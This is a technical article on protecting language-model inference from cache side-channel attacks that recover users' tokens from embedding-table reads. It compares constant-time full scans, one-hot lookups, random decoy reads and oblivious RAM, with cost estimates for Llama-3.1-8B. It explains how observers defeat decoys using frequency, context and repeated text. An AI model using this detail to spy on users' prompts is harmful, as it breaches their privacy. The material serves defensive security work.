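
The safety conditions come from measurements on particular chips, and a test that finds no difference cannot prove that none exists. Jiang and Zhang left processors from other manufacturers for future work. For an embedding scan, the cautious choice is to load every line in full and then apply the mask in the registers, where Intel does document that timing does not depend on the mask. This takes a few more instructions but does not rely on how a masked load behaves.

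### Which parts of a language model already comply

Dense matrix multiplication already satisfies the rules on branches and addresses. On some processors, it can break the rule on instruction timing, because the input text can produce numbers so close to zero that arithmetic on them is slower. Programs commonly avoid this by telling the processor to treat such numbers as zero. Umar and colleagues set floating-point leaks aside as a separate problem.

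Some smaller steps run in constant time only if the programmer writes them that way. ReLU, a common activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero. A scalar version, which handles one number at a time, might test whether x is negative and branch on the result. The constant-time version computes max(x, 0) with the same single instruction whatever the value of x, and vectorised code usually does this already for speed.

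The search for the highest-scoring token is more revealing. If the program branches each time it finds a new maximum, it last takes that branch at the token it chooses, so a perfect branch trace identifies the output token exactly. With 128,000 scores in random order, the program would take the branch only about 12 times on average, leaving an attacker few events to sort through.

Masked selection fixes the search. At each position i, the program sets a mask m to all ones if the new score is higher than the best so far and to all zeros otherwise, and then computes

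best = (score AND m) OR (best AND NOT m)

choice = (i AND m) OR (choice AND NOT m)

The constant-time version performs both updates at every position, though they usually change nothing. The search already had to read every score, so this adds a few register operations but no extra pass through memory.

Programs that sort the scores before random sampling can replace the ordinary sort with a sorting network, which compares a fixed sequence of pairs and uses masks to swap those that are out of order. The lookups in the tokenizer, embedding table and detokenizer are harder to fix efficiently, because a constant-time version has to read the whole table.

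## Reading the whole embedding table for every token

A constant-time embedding lookup reads about a gigabyte of memory to fetch one 8-kilobyte row. Adiletta and Sunar suggested making embedding accesses uniform, as cryptographic libraries do, but did not test the idea and warned that the extra reads would slow inference. For a typical language model the slowdown can be small, because the model already reads many gigabytes of other weights for each token.

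### The scan

Let E be an embedding table with V rows, t the secret token number, and out a buffer the size of one row, initially filled with zeros. The program works through the table in order:

```
for each row number i from 0 to V - 1:
    m = all ones if i equals t, otherwise all zeros
    for each 64-byte piece j of row i:
        out[j] = (E[i][j] AND m) OR (out[j] AND NOT m)
```

The program uses masked selection, computing the mask m without a branch. The last line copies the row into the buffer at row t and writes the buffer's existing contents back at every other row. The program must read to the end of the table even after finding row t, because stopping early would make the running time proportional to t.

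Umar and colleagues wrote such a scan with Intel's AVX-512 instructions. Their program turns the result of the comparison into a bit mask, and a blend instruction uses the mask to choose between the table's data and the buffer's. If the length of a row is not a multiple of 64 bytes, masked loads and stores handle the remainder. The masks for these loads and stores depend only on the width of the table, which is public.

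The writes have to be as uniform as the reads. If the program read every row but wrote to the buffer only when it found the right one, the timing of that write would reveal the row's position, because the scan moves at a steady pace. If a scan of 128,256 rows takes 5.3 milliseconds, each row takes about 41 nanoseconds, and an observer who could time the write to within a microsecond would narrow the token down to about 25 neighbouring rows.

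Writing to the buffer at every row solves this, as does keeping part of the output in registers. A row of 8,192 bytes does not fit in the 32 AVX-512 registers, which hold 64 bytes each, but the program can divide the table into eight vertical strips and scan them one after another. It then needs 16 registers for the output and writes to memory only at the end of each strip, at a point that does not depend on the token.

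Scanning only part of the table would be much faster. For example, a program could divide the 128,256 rows into 64 blocks of 2,004 and scan only the block that contains the token, in about 82 microseconds. But an observer would then learn exactly which block contains the token. Weiss and colleagues recovered the meaning of most responses from traces that sorted tokens into 64 groups, even though those traces were noisy.

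### The same lookup as a matrix multiplication

The scan is equivalent to carrying out the multiplications by zero that an ordinary lookup skips. The vector with a single 1 at position t is called one-hot, and multiplying it by the table gives

0 × row 0 + … + 1 × row t + … + 0 × row V − 1 = row t.

For a prompt of n tokens, stacking the one-hot vectors gives a matrix with n rows and V columns, and multiplying it once by the embedding table produces all n embeddings. Dense matrix multiplication reads its inputs in a fixed order, so it can replace the hand-written scan and run on any hardware with a good multiplication routine. Cryptographic methods that compute on encrypted data also look up embeddings this way.

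Google's *Source code for maxtext.layers.embeddings*, part of its MaxText software for language models, includes both kinds of lookup. With ordinary indexing, the program fetches only the rows it needs. With the use_iota_embed option, it compares each token number with every number from 0 to V − 1 to produce one-hot vectors, then multiplies them by the table. The option probably exists for speed on certain accelerators, but it has the access pattern needed for a constant-time lookup.

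Comparing the token with every position matters because the more obvious way to build a one-hot vector, filling it with zeros and writing a 1 at position t, writes to an address that depends on the token. At 2 bytes per number, the vector for a vocabulary of 128,256 fills 4,008 cache lines, and knowing which line receives the 1 would narrow the token down to 32 candidates before the multiplication started.

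The multiplication is safe only if the routine multiplies by the zeros too. Some routines check for zeros and skip the work, which would be a security flaw here because only row t would be read. The R Project, which maintains a programming language for statistics, patched its copy of BLAS, a standard set of matrix routines, to remove optimisations that assume any number times zero is zero, because that assumption gives the wrong answer for infinite or undefined values. Storing the one-hot vectors in a sparse format, which records only the positions of the non-zero numbers, would also cause only row t to be read.

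A software update can also remove the protection without anyone noticing. Watson (2023), in *Switch to using take for embedding layers (#229)*, replaced the one-hot multiplication in the embedding layer of Keras, a machine-learning library, with an indexed read. The change added four lines and deleted three. The indexed read returns the same embeddings with far less work, so it is a sensible improvement for ordinary users. But because the embeddings are the same, a test that checks only the output would not detect that the lookup had begun to leak. Developers who rely on the one-hot method need to record the addresses that the compiled program reads for different tokens and check that they match.

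### The cost for Llama-3.1-8B

The overheads below are calculated from the model's dimensions, not measured. Llama-3.1-8B's embedding table has 128,256 rows of 4,096 numbers and takes up about 1.05 GB at 2 bytes per number.

The server that Umar and colleagues used has eight channels of DDR4-3200 memory, which can deliver at most about 205 GB/s. At 200 GB/s, one scan takes 5.3 milliseconds. A single core usually cannot read memory that fast, so the program would give each core a fixed share of the rows. Only one core's share contains the token's row, so the other cores end up with buffers full of zeros, and combining all the buffers with OR gives the row.

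The model has 8.03 billion weights, or 16.1 GB, and the embedding table makes up 6.5% of that. An ordinary decode step for one user reads one row of the table and essentially all of the other 15.0 GB, which takes at least 75 milliseconds at 200 GB/s. Scanning the whole table raises this to about 80 milliseconds, an increase of 7%.

Running the lookup as a matrix multiplication increases arithmetic by the same proportion. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, so the one-hot product takes about 1.05 billion operations per token. The model's other weights take about 15 billion, not counting the part of attention that grows with text length.

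At every decode step, the output layer already reads a whole matrix the size of the embedding table. In Llama-3.1-8B, this matrix is separate from the embedding table. A full scan of the embedding table therefore takes about as much work as an output layer, which every language model of this kind already runs.

Where the two layers share one matrix, the program might be able to avoid the second pass. Suppose the model always picks the token with the highest score. As the program scores each row, it could use the mask that updates the best score to also copy the row into a buffer. At the end of the pass, the buffer would hold the chosen token's embedding for the next step. This would add register work and writes to a small buffer, but hardly any traffic to main memory. It would not help with Llama-3.1-8B, or with the prompt, whose tokens do not come from the output layer.

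Quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits, makes the scan faster. Adiletta and Sunar attacked Llama-3.1-8B in the Q8_0 format, which stores 32 weights in 34 bytes. This reduces the table to 0.56 GB and the scan to 2.8 milliseconds. The other weights shrink as well, so the scan still adds about 7% to the data that each decode step reads. If a developer compressed the layers to half a byte per weight but left the embedding table at 2 bytes, the scan would add 28%.

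Masked selection works directly on compressed data because it only copies bits. The program can select the compressed row and its scaling factors, then decompress only that row. A matrix multiplication has to decompress every row, either beforehand or during the multiplication.

### Sharing one pass between tokens

Umar and colleagues' program scans the whole table again for every token in a batch. That makes no difference when one user is waiting for one token, but a prompt of 256 tokens would need 256 scans. For Llama-3.1-8B, those scans would read 269 GB, about 18 times the size of all the other weights together. In Umar and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 medium, a much smaller model, separate scans almost tripled the time to first token for a 256-token prompt.

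It is better to read the table once, in blocks of rows small enough to stay in the cache, and run the masked selection for every token on each block before loading the next. The order of reads is the same for every prompt of a given length. Matrix multiplication routines already divide their work in much the same way, so the one-hot version gets this benefit automatically.

| Tokens looked up together | Read from memory, one scan per token | Time at 200 GB/s | Read from memory, one shared pass | Time at 200 GB/s | Operations as a matrix product |
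|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 GB | 5.3 ms | 1.05 GB | 5.3 ms | 1.05 billion |
| 12 | 12.6 GB | 63 ms | 1.05 GB | 5.3 ms | 12.6 billion |
| 256 | 269 GB | 1.3 s | 1.05 GB | 5.3 ms | 269 billion |

For large batches, the time for a shared pass is only a lower limit on the lookup time. Sharing reduces memory traffic but not computation, because the program still has to apply a mask to every row for every token. With 256 tokens, that takes 4.2 billion blends of 64 bytes each, or 269 billion operations as a matrix product. The rest of the model needs about 3.8 trillion operations for the same prompt, so the lookup would add around 7% to the running time if both ran equally efficiently.

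Likewise, when decoding for several users at once, one pass can fetch the next row for all of them. Umar and colleagues noticed that some sharing also happens by accident when several threads scan the same table for different lookups, because one thread can use data that another has just brought into the cache.

Prompts often repeat tokens, so a program that looks up tokens in a batch could save work by looking up each different token once and copying the result. This is unsafe because the amount of work would then reveal how many different tokens the prompt contained, and the copying could reveal where they were repeated. A constant-time program does a separate lookup for every position.

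### Tables with millions of rows

The scan adds relatively little work to a language model because the embedding table is a small part of the model, which reads nearly all its weights anyway. Recommendation models, which predict for instance whether a user will click on an advertisement, consist mostly of embedding tables. They have tens to hundreds of these tables, for attributes such as a user's city or the products they have viewed, and the neural networks that process the embeddings are small. An ordinary prediction reads only a few rows from the tables, so it uses a small fraction of the model.

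Umar and colleagues modelled a system on data released by Meta, with 788 tables of up to 40 million rows. At 64 numbers per row and 4 bytes per number, the largest table takes up about 10 GB, and scanning it once at 200 GB/s would take 51 milliseconds. The tables total nearly 1 TB, so scanning them all once would take about five seconds. In their test, which used one thread and scanned separately for each of 32 requests, the lookups took 58 minutes, compared with 52 milliseconds without protection.

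Sharing a pass between thousands of requests would reduce the work per request, but each user would still have to wait for the pass to finish. Umar and colleagues say such systems usually have a response time limit of up to hundreds of milliseconds. The scan remains practical for the small tables in the same model. One advertising data set they mention has a two-row table for gender, and reading both rows takes almost no time.

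### When the model runs on a GPU

The 7% estimate assumes that the embedding table and the rest of the model are in the same memory. Local software often keeps the embedding table on the CPU, because an ordinary lookup takes so little work that moving the table to the GPU gains very little. The output matrix is more likely to be on the GPU. The developers of llama.cpp proposed moving it there before the other layers when only part of the model fits, partly because it is the largest single block of weights.

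With this split, the CPU has to read an extra gigabyte per token, while the GPU does its share of the work much faster. A graphics card that reads 1,000 GB/s needs at least 15 milliseconds to read the other 15.0 GB of Llama-3.1-8B. A 5.3-millisecond scan on a server's CPU would add 35% to that. On a desktop computer with two channels of the same memory instead of eight, the scan would take about 21 milliseconds and more than double the time per token.

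For a single user, the scan is hard to overlap with GPU work, so it delays each token. The CPU cannot start the scan until the model has chosen a token, and the GPU cannot start the next step until it has that token's embedding. A server with many users could divide them into two groups and scan for one while the GPU works on the other.

Copying the whole table to the GPU for each lookup would also make the CPU's reads uniform. Google's MaxText can do this when it keeps a model's weights in the main computer's memory, moving the complete table to the accelerator before selecting any rows. The accelerator still reads only the rows it needs, unless the one-hot option is on. The copy is also slow. It would take 33 milliseconds per step over a 32 GB/s connection, a typical maximum for a recent graphics card.

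Keeping the table permanently on the GPU avoids the copying. At 1,000 GB/s, a full scan there takes about 1 millisecond, which brings the increase back to 7%. The scan may be unnecessary on a separate graphics card if the only threat is a program watching the CPU's caches.

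## Adding random decoy reads

A full scan hides the row in use among 128,255 others. Reading just a few of those other rows, chosen at random, would be much faster. Adiletta and Sunar proposed that the program defend against the attack by also reading embedding rows for unused tokens during inference, so that a cache hit would no longer prove that a token appeared in the text. They did not test the idea, and they wrote that more research was needed on whether the delay would make extra reads impractical. They still concluded that measures such as random reads were probably necessary to protect users' privacy.

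The delay is tiny. But even with decoy reads, the program reads the real row every time, and an observer can identify that row in several ways.

The proposal does not specify how many decoys to read, which ones or when. Suppose that for each real lookup the program draws k decoy tokens from a probability distribution over the vocabulary, shuffles them with the real token, reads all k + 1 rows in full and keeps only the real token's row. The program should read the decoys in the same step as the real token, because Gao and colleagues' language model learned to discard hits that occurred at random moments.

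### What a single row gives away

The simplest choice is to draw the decoys uniformly, with every row equally likely. Let V be the number of rows and p the frequency of a particular token, meaning its share of all the tokens in ordinary text. If the model is not using that token, the program reads its row as a decoy with probability k/(V − 1). By Bayes' rule, an observer who sees the program read the row can conclude that the token is real with probability

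p / (p + (1 − p) × k/(V − 1)).

With 10 decoys and the 128,256 rows of Llama-3.1-8B, k/(V − 1) is about 0.000078. If a common token such as "the" makes up 3% of the text, a read of its row is real with a probability of about 99.7%. For a token that occurs once in a million, the probability is about 1.3%.

| Frequency of the token | 10 decoys | 100 decoys | 1,000 decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 99.7% | 97.5% | 79.9% |
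| 1 in 1,000 | 92.8% | 56.2% | 11.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 56.2% | 11.4% | 1.3% |
| 1 in a million | 1.3% | 0.13% | 0.013% |

Uniform decoys protect common tokens poorly because most tokens in the vocabulary are rare, so a decoy almost never lands on a common token's row. With 10 decoys, a read of a row is more likely to be real than a decoy if the row's token occurs more often than about once in 12,800 tokens. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the nth most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/n. If token frequencies do too, about 1,000 tokens are above that threshold, and together they make up about 61% of the text.

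This calculation treats each token separately and ignores the rest of the sentence. On that basis, uniform decoys seem to help most with rare tokens, which include the names and technical terms that carry much of the meaning.

Uniform decoys hinder an observer even less if the observer watches only about 200 rows, the number that worked best for Adiletta and Sunar. With ten decoys per lookup, the chance of a false hit on a watched row is about 10 × 200/128,255 per step, or one false hit every 64 steps. If the watched rows belong to the 200 most common tokens, which make up 48% of text under Zipf's law, the model would read them about 30 times in those 64 steps. The observer will miss some reads, but that should reduce real and false hits alike. Making false hits as frequent as real ones would take about 300 decoys per lookup.

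False hits also take up the observer's time. In a test with about 200 watched rows, Adiletta and Sunar lost roughly 5% of the tokens for every 100 microseconds they spent handling a hit. One extra hit every 64 steps would hardly matter. Adiletta and Sunar also suggested changing the list of watched rows as the text progresses, for instance by switching to capitalised words after a full stop. Uniform decoys are chosen without regard to context, so they would seldom land on the rows such an observer was watching.

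### Decoys that resemble the text

One fix is to draw decoys with the same frequencies as real tokens, so that "the" turns up as a decoy about as often as it does in the text. Suppose the program reads rows a, b and c. The probability of this combination is the product of the three rows' frequencies, whichever row is real. Frequency therefore no longer helps the observer pick out the real row. With k decoys, each row is real with probability 1/(k + 1), or about 9% for 10 decoys.

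With 10 decoys per step, a 20-token passage has 11²⁰ possible sequences, but nearly all of them are gibberish because words do not occur independently. An observer can use a language model to look for the fluent one.

Entropy gives a rough idea of how many decoys it would take to prevent this. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Let H₁ be the entropy of a single token without context, and H_c its entropy once the preceding tokens are known. After seeing k + 1 equally likely rows, the observer is left with about log₂(k + 1) bits of uncertainty, so the rows have supplied H₁ − log₂(k + 1) bits. Context supplies the rest if those bits are at least as many as H_c. To prevent the observer from singling out one sequence, the number of decoys must therefore satisfy

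k + 1 > 2^(H₁ − H_c).

Counting sequences leads to the same condition. There are (k + 1)ⁿ ways to pick one row from each of n steps. A sequence of random decoys looks like real text with probability about 2^(−n(H₁ − H_c)). Multiplying the two gives the expected number of false but fluent sequences. This number shrinks towards zero as the text gets longer unless k + 1 exceeds the threshold.

For a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens that follows Zipf's law, H₁ is 11.7 bits. If a good language model reduces the uncertainty, H_c, to 3 bits per token, a plausible figure for ordinary prose, the threshold is 2^8.7, or about 415 decoys per lookup. The threshold is sensitive to both assumptions. With H₁ at 10 bits and H_c at 4, about 63 decoys would be enough. Text written by a language model is often more predictable than human prose, and with H₁ still at 11.7 bits and H_c at 1, the threshold rises to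 about 1,660.

In the extreme case, the observer has the same model, has already recovered the prompt, and knows that the server always picks the highest-scoring token. The observer can then compute the response without looking at the cache, so no number of decoys can hide it.

The estimate assumes that the observer sees every row without error and has a language model that predicts the text as well as H_c implies, and that the text is long. An observer with a noisy view of the cache would have to rely more on context, so fewer decoys might stop it. Even below the threshold, an observer will get some tokens wrong where a decoy fits the context, such as a different number in a sentence about prices. Above the threshold, the observer may still work out the subject of the text, because important words tend to recur, unlike random decoys.

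The attack on the detokenizer suggests that the threshold is realistic. Weiss and colleagues reduced the vocabulary to 64 groups, so their trace could supply at most 6 bits per token, and noise lowered that further. They still recovered the meaning of most responses, working in 32-token segments and using each recovered segment as context for the next. With 10 frequency-matched decoys, an observer who sees every row gets about 8.2 bits per token. Reducing this to 6 bits would take about 51 decoys, and Weiss and colleagues needed fewer than 6 bits.

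Matching the decoys to ordinary text doesn't protect API keys either. Suppose each token of a key is one of about 250 likely candidates, and a typical candidate makes up one in 100,000 tokens of ordinary text. Once the observer realises the user is pasting a key, the prior probability of each candidate is about 1/250, while the chance that one of the 10 decoys is that candidate is only about 1/10,000. If the observer sees the program read a candidate's row, the probability that the read is real is about 98%. To protect the key, the program would need to use decoys that look like parts of keys when the user pastes one.

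During decoding, the program could draw k decoy tokens, in addition to the real one, from the probabilities the model has just calculated for the next token. At that step, the observer would have no reason to prefer one token over another, but the next step would reveal which token was real. If the real token was "cat" and a decoy was "car", the model would continue from "cat", and the next set of rows might contain "purred", "slept" and "meowed". Also, where the model is almost certain of the next token, nearly all the draws would be that token.

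To avoid this, the server would have to continue every decoy as well, running k complete false conversations alongside the real one. That would multiply the work by k + 1, and the observer would still recover the real text among the k + 1 candidates. With k = 10, an attacker looking for an API key could try all 11.

### Repeated text

Fresh decoys also fail if the same text passes through the model more than once. The program draws new decoys each time but always reads the real row, so the observer only has to find the rows that recur. With 10 uniform decoys per position, two runs share on average 10 × 10/128,255 decoys at a given position, or about one for every 1,280 positions. Two observations are therefore almost enough to recover the text exactly, without a language model.

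Frequency-matched decoys take slightly more runs to eliminate, because common words turn up by chance in more than one run. Under Zipf's law, an average of about 0.7 false tokens per position would survive two runs and about 0.25 would survive three. Most of these would be words like "the", which context can easily rule out.

Conversations with language models often repeat text. Adiletta and Sunar point out that a user may ask the model to write a program containing an API key and later ask for changes, which makes the model write the key again. Even if the key's position changes, the observer can line up the two passages by looking for a run of steps that share a row.

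Even text that occurs only once may leave two traces, because the program looks up each generated token in both the detokenizer and the embedding table. If the two tables use independent decoys, an observer who can see both lookups can immediately find the real token by comparing the two lists. The same applies to prompts if the observer can also watch the tokenizer. The program would therefore need to use the same decoys for a token in every table.

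Another way to deal with repetition is to give each token a fixed set of decoys, but the set then identifies the token. Whenever the model used "cat", the program would read the same 11 rows, so comparing two runs would reveal nothing new. However, there are so many ways to choose 10 decoys from 128,255 rows that virtually every token would have a different set. An observer could therefore decode the sets like a substitution cipher, in which each symbol always stands for the same letter. The most frequent set probably belongs to a very common token, and the observer can work out the others from context.

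An observer who can send requests to the same server can learn which rows accompany which token without breaking the cipher. Weiss and colleagues learned the layout of a detokenizer by asking the model to repeat sequences of 10 chosen tokens five times each, and the observer could use the same kind of request here. If the sets changed every day, the observer would only have to repeat those requests.

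Researchers have found similar weaknesses in defences that hide the numbers in a model's calculations. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)*, a 2026 proposal for protecting inference on shared GPUs, discusses schemes that shuffle a model's weights or intermediate results in a fixed way.

These are fast, but according to *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026), an attacker who knows the model can break them by collecting statistics over many runs. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes attacks on systems that mask numbers with noise mixed from a fixed set of precomputed vectors. Enlarging the set did not stop the attack. Using a random subset for each query increased the number of samples the attacker needed, but the attack still recovered all possible combinations of the noise vectors every time.

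Masked numbers are usually protected with fresh noise each time, which works because the noise changes every number the attacker sees. Fresh decoys leave the real address unchanged, so repeated reads reveal more than they would if the decoys stayed the same.

A fixed scheme could avoid giving each token its own set of reads by dividing the vocabulary into about 11,660 groups of 11 tokens and always reading the whole group. Every token in a group would then produce the same reads, however often the text repeats. But this amounts to scanning one small block of the table, which reveals even more than scanning one of 64 large blocks.

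### Why a partial read gives no guarantee

All these calculations depend on what the observer knows about the text. Differential privacy provides a way to judge a defence without making such assumptions. It limits how much the probability of any observation can change when one secret is replaced by another. For a table lookup, the condition is that for every pair of tokens i and j and every set S of possible observations,

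P(observation in S | token i) ≤ e^ε × P(observation in S | token j) + δ.

If ε and δ are both 0, the observations have the same distribution for every token, as they do with a full scan. With a larger ε, an observation can be up to e^ε times as likely for one token as for another. δ allows for exceptions to this limit, so it should be very small.

Toledo, Danezis and Goldberg (2016), in *Lower-Cost ϵ-Private Information Retrieval*, applied a definition of this kind to people who want to look up records in a public database without revealing their choice to whoever runs it. An embedding table poses much the same problem, since the observer knows what each row contains. Earlier systems hid web searches, location queries and lookups of internet addresses among dummy requests. Toledo and colleagues proved that dummy requests cannot satisfy the definition with δ = 0 for any finite ε unless they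 cover the whole database.

Suppose the program looks up token i and does not read row j. If the token had been j, the program would have read row j, so this observation would have had probability zero. Multiplying zero by e^ε still gives zero, so the condition fails for any ε. With 10 decoys, an observer who sees every read can rule out all but 11 of the 128,256 tokens.

Allowing δ to be greater than 0 hardly helps. Patel, Persiano and Yeo (2019), in *What Storage Access Privacy is Achievable with Small Overhead?*, proved that a scheme that always returns the right record and remembers nothing between lookups must read at least (1 − δ)n of the n records on average, whatever the value of ε. When the token is j, the probability of not reading row j is zero. By the condition, the probability of not reading row j when the token is i is therefore at most e^ε × 0 + δ = δ. The program must read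 each row with a probability of at least 1 − δ, and adding these probabilities over all n rows gives the result.

For k decoys, this means δ is at least 1 − (k + 1)/n. With 10 decoys and 128,256 rows, δ is at least 0.9999, which is almost no guarantee. Reducing δ to 0.01 would require reading about 127,000 rows, so the program might as well read them all. The bound holds for any distribution of decoys, including one that matches the context perfectly.

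Patel and colleagues also warn against a scheme that always reads the wanted record and reads each of the others with probability 1/n, for about two reads on average. Its δ is at least (n − 1)/n, although it might appear to provide a weak guarantee with ε around log n and δ = 0.

The program can get around the theorem by occasionally leaving out the real read and reading only decoys. The absence of a row then no longer proves that the token was a different one. Patel and colleagues showed that such a scheme can satisfy the definition with δ = 0, but that it must read at least (n − 1)(1 − α)/e^ε records on average, where α is the probability of leaving out the real one. With α at 1% and ε at 1, that is still about 46,700 rows of the embedding table. With only about 11 rows, ε would have to be at least 9.4, so some observations could be over 11,000 times as likely for one token as for another.

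Leaving out the real read would also give the model a wrong embedding. At a 1% omission rate, this would affect two or three tokens in a 256-token prompt. The program couldn't fix the error by retrying until it read the real row, because it would then always read that row and the first theorem would apply again.

A program that stores data between lookups can avoid such errors. In another scheme by Patel and colleagues, the program keeps a few randomly chosen rows in a private stash. If the wanted row is there, the program reads a random row of the table instead. This returns the right row every time and takes a constant number of reads, but ε grows with the logarithm of the table's size. With an average of 100 rows in the stash, the program would still read the wanted row from the table in all but about one in 1,280 lookups. Oblivious RAM provides a much stronger guarantee by moving the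 data after each read as well as making dummy accesses.

Other users' requests can also serve as decoys. If a server looks up tokens for many users in one batch, an observer may not be able to tell which rows belong to which user. These decoys require no extra reads, and they form fluent text of their own. Toledo and colleagues showed that mixing dummy requests from many users makes δ shrink as the number of users grows. In their worst case, the attacker knows what everyone else is requesting. If each user reads 11 rows, the batch would need about 59,000 users to bring their bound on the probability that a given row goes unread down to 1%. For any realistic batch, the protection depends on the attacker not knowing the other users' conversations.

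The definition also covers only one changed lookup at a time, and ε adds up when two texts differ in many tokens. Toledo and colleagues advise users of schemes with ε above 0 to limit repeated or related queries, but the tokens of a sentence are always related.

These theorems apply to an observer who sees every read. The operator of a trusted execution environment comes close to this, and Lee and colleagues assume that the operator can trace a tokenizer's reads to the nearest cache line. A co-located program that misses many reads cannot rule out a token just because it saw no hit. Decoys may therefore make an attack by such a program harder, but how much harder depends on the quality of its measurements, which could improve.

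### Experiments with noise

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of decoy reads on a language model's embedding table. The nearest experiments concern other secrets or other kinds of noise.

Hu, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints*, tried to discover the design of image-recognition networks from memory traffic on an Nvidia K40 graphics card. Their attacker could see when the GPU read or wrote memory and at which addresses, but not the data. They used a network borrowed from speech recognition to infer the sequence of layers from the duration of each operation and the volume of reads and writes.

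Hu and colleagues tested how well the attack coped with noise by adding random errors to the recorded volumes, not by running dummy reads. The error rate is the number of layers that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct the result, divided by the true number of layers. It was about 0.08 without noise, stayed at 0.08 with 5% noise and rose to 0.16 with 30%. They concluded that fake memory traffic would do little to disrupt the attack. They thought it might be more useful to add false links between layers by having the GPU write dummy data and read it back later.

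Context made the attack resistant to noise. Networks tend to follow the same patterns, such as a convolution (a filter applied across the image) followed by a normalisation step, so the order of the layers helped to correct mistakes about individual ones. When Hu and colleagues classified each layer separately, the error rate rose from 0.18 for simple networks to 0.5 for complex ones. With context, it rose only from 0.065 to 0.104. Language has a similar structure. But 30% noise is much less than 10 decoys per real read would produce, so we can learn little from their result about large numbers of decoys.

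Other researchers got a much larger effect by adding whole computations. They had used Flush+Reload to count the layers of ResNet50, an image-recognition network, from calls to shared library functions, with about three errors per attempt. Running a tiny second network at the same time raised the number of errors to between about 1,280 and 2,210 and made inference 33% to 47% slower. Adding layers and splitting some paths in three of ResNet50's 16 blocks produced about 29 errors and made inference 34% slower.

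Those numbers overstate the protection because the attack counted every call it saw. An attacker who knew about the tiny network could look for its repeating pattern and subtract it. The attackers who recovered text from language models trained their software on noisy traces, so a fair test of decoy reads would have to let the attacker train on traces that contain decoys.

Random noise had only a small effect in a test on a language model's network traffic. Services that send their answers one token at a time can reveal the length of each token through the size of the encrypted packets. *Whisper Leak* (2025) reports that adding random-length data to each token to hide this lowered the attacker's score only from 97.5% to 92.9%, where a perfect classifier scores 100%. The remaining leak probably came from the packets' timing and total size, since random additions tend to average out over a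 long answer.

Noise can work better if it replaces the revealing signal. A server answers faster when it has already processed part of a prompt, and *Mirage* (2026) presents a defence against remote clients who exploit this difference. The server holds back the first token so that its delay resembles that of an unseen prompt. In tests on 500 samples and three models, this reduced the attacker's success almost to the level of guessing. Decoy reads cannot disguise the real read in this way, because the program still has to fetch the real row from its usual address.

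### The cost of decoys and some ways to get them wrong

Decoy reads take very little time. At 200 GB/s, a server reads one row of Llama-3.1-8B's embedding table in about 0.04 microseconds. Even if the processor had to wait 370 cycles for each of the row's 128 cache lines in turn, one decoy would take 16 microseconds at 3 billion cycles per second. Ten decoys would then add 0.2% to a decode step of 75 milliseconds.

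| Extra rows read per lookup | Data read | Time at 200 GB/s | Added to a 75 ms decode step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82 kB | 0.4 µs | 0.0005% |
| 415 | 3.4 MB | 17 µs | 0.02% |
| 1,660 | 13.6 MB | 68 µs | 0.09% |
| 128,255 (full scan) | 1.05 GB | 5.3 ms | 7% |

The full scan also adds little time, however, so replacing it with decoys saves at most about 7% of the decode time when the whole model runs from the same memory, but the developer loses the scan's guarantee, which holds whatever the observer knows. Decoys are more attractive for recommendation models, whose largest tables take too long to scan, but those tables also have many more rows that the observer can rule out.

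Mistakes in the program can remove even the limited protection that decoys offer. An attacker can easily identify the real row if the program reads all 128 cache lines of that row but only the first line of each decoy, or if it copies only the real row to the output buffer. The program can avoid both problems by applying masked selection to all k + 1 rows, as a full scan does to the whole table.

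The program also has to choose the decoys without revealing which ones it chose. Drawing tokens according to their frequency usually means searching a table of probabilities at addresses that depend on the result. An observer who sees a search for 10 of the 11 tokens knows that the remaining one is real. Shuffling the list can leak in the same way if the program swaps entries at addresses that depend on the random order. Both steps therefore need constant-time code. The random numbers must also be unpredictable, because an observer who can reproduce them can identify the decoys.

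Finally, a compiler may delete the decoy reads, because compilers routinely remove reads whose results the program never uses. Marking the reads as volatile prevents this by telling the compiler to keep them. Masked selection makes deletion less likely because every row then takes part in calculating the result. A test of the output would not reveal the deletion, just as it would not reveal the loss of a one-hot lookup.

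## Oblivious RAM: moving the data between reads

Decoy reads give little protection because the rows never move, so an observer who knows the table's layout can tell which rows the program read. Oblivious RAM (ORAM) also makes dummy accesses, but it stores the rows in a secret order that changes as the program accesses them. The observer still sees every address but no longer knows which row is stored there, so a dummy access looks the same as a real one.

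### The guarantee

Goldreich and Ostrovsky introduced ORAM to protect software from piracy. Later work usually describes a trusted client that stores its data on an untrusted server. *Path ORAM* (Stefanov, van Dijk and colleagues, 2012) uses the standard definition. An ORAM is secure if, for any two sequences of requests of the same length, no feasible calculation can distinguish the sequences of memory accesses that the ORAM makes to answer them, except with negligible probability. The ORAM must also return the right data, except with negligible probability.

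When an embedding table is stored in oblivious RAM, looking up "the" four times produces accesses that look like those for four different rare words. The observer cannot tell which row the model looked up, how long ago it last looked up that row, or whether two lookups were for the same row, so repeating a text reveals nothing new.

The number and timing of the client's requests remain visible, because Stefanov and colleagues, like the earlier work they build on, do not try to hide them. If each token requires one lookup, an observer can still count the tokens in the prompt and the response.

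ORAM can read far fewer than n rows per lookup. Patel and colleagues' lower bound doesn't rule this out, because it covers only schemes that keep no state between lookups, and an ORAM records where it has put the data. An ORAM also has to start from a secret order. The order of rows in a model file is public, so the program must shuffle the table before the first lookup without revealing where each row goes.

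### Square-root ORAM on a table of 16 entries

Lee and colleagues describe a simple scheme called square-root ORAM. For a table of 16 entries, the program adds √16 = 4 dummy entries and stores all 20 in a random order. It uses a function with a secret key to calculate each entry's slot from its number, so it doesn't have to look the slot up. The program also keeps a stash, a buffer that holds up to four recently read entries.

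For each lookup, the program scans the whole stash. If the entry is not there, the program reads it from its slot in the table; otherwise, it reads the next unused dummy. In both cases it writes one block to the next place in the stash, so the write address depends only on the number of lookups so far.

Suppose the program needs entries 7, 3, 7 and 12:

| Lookup | Wanted entry | In the stash? | Block read from the table | Slot the observer sees |
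|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | No | Entry 7 | 13 |
| 2 | 3 | No | Entry 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | Yes | First dummy | 18 |
| 4 | 12 | No | Entry 12 | 5 |

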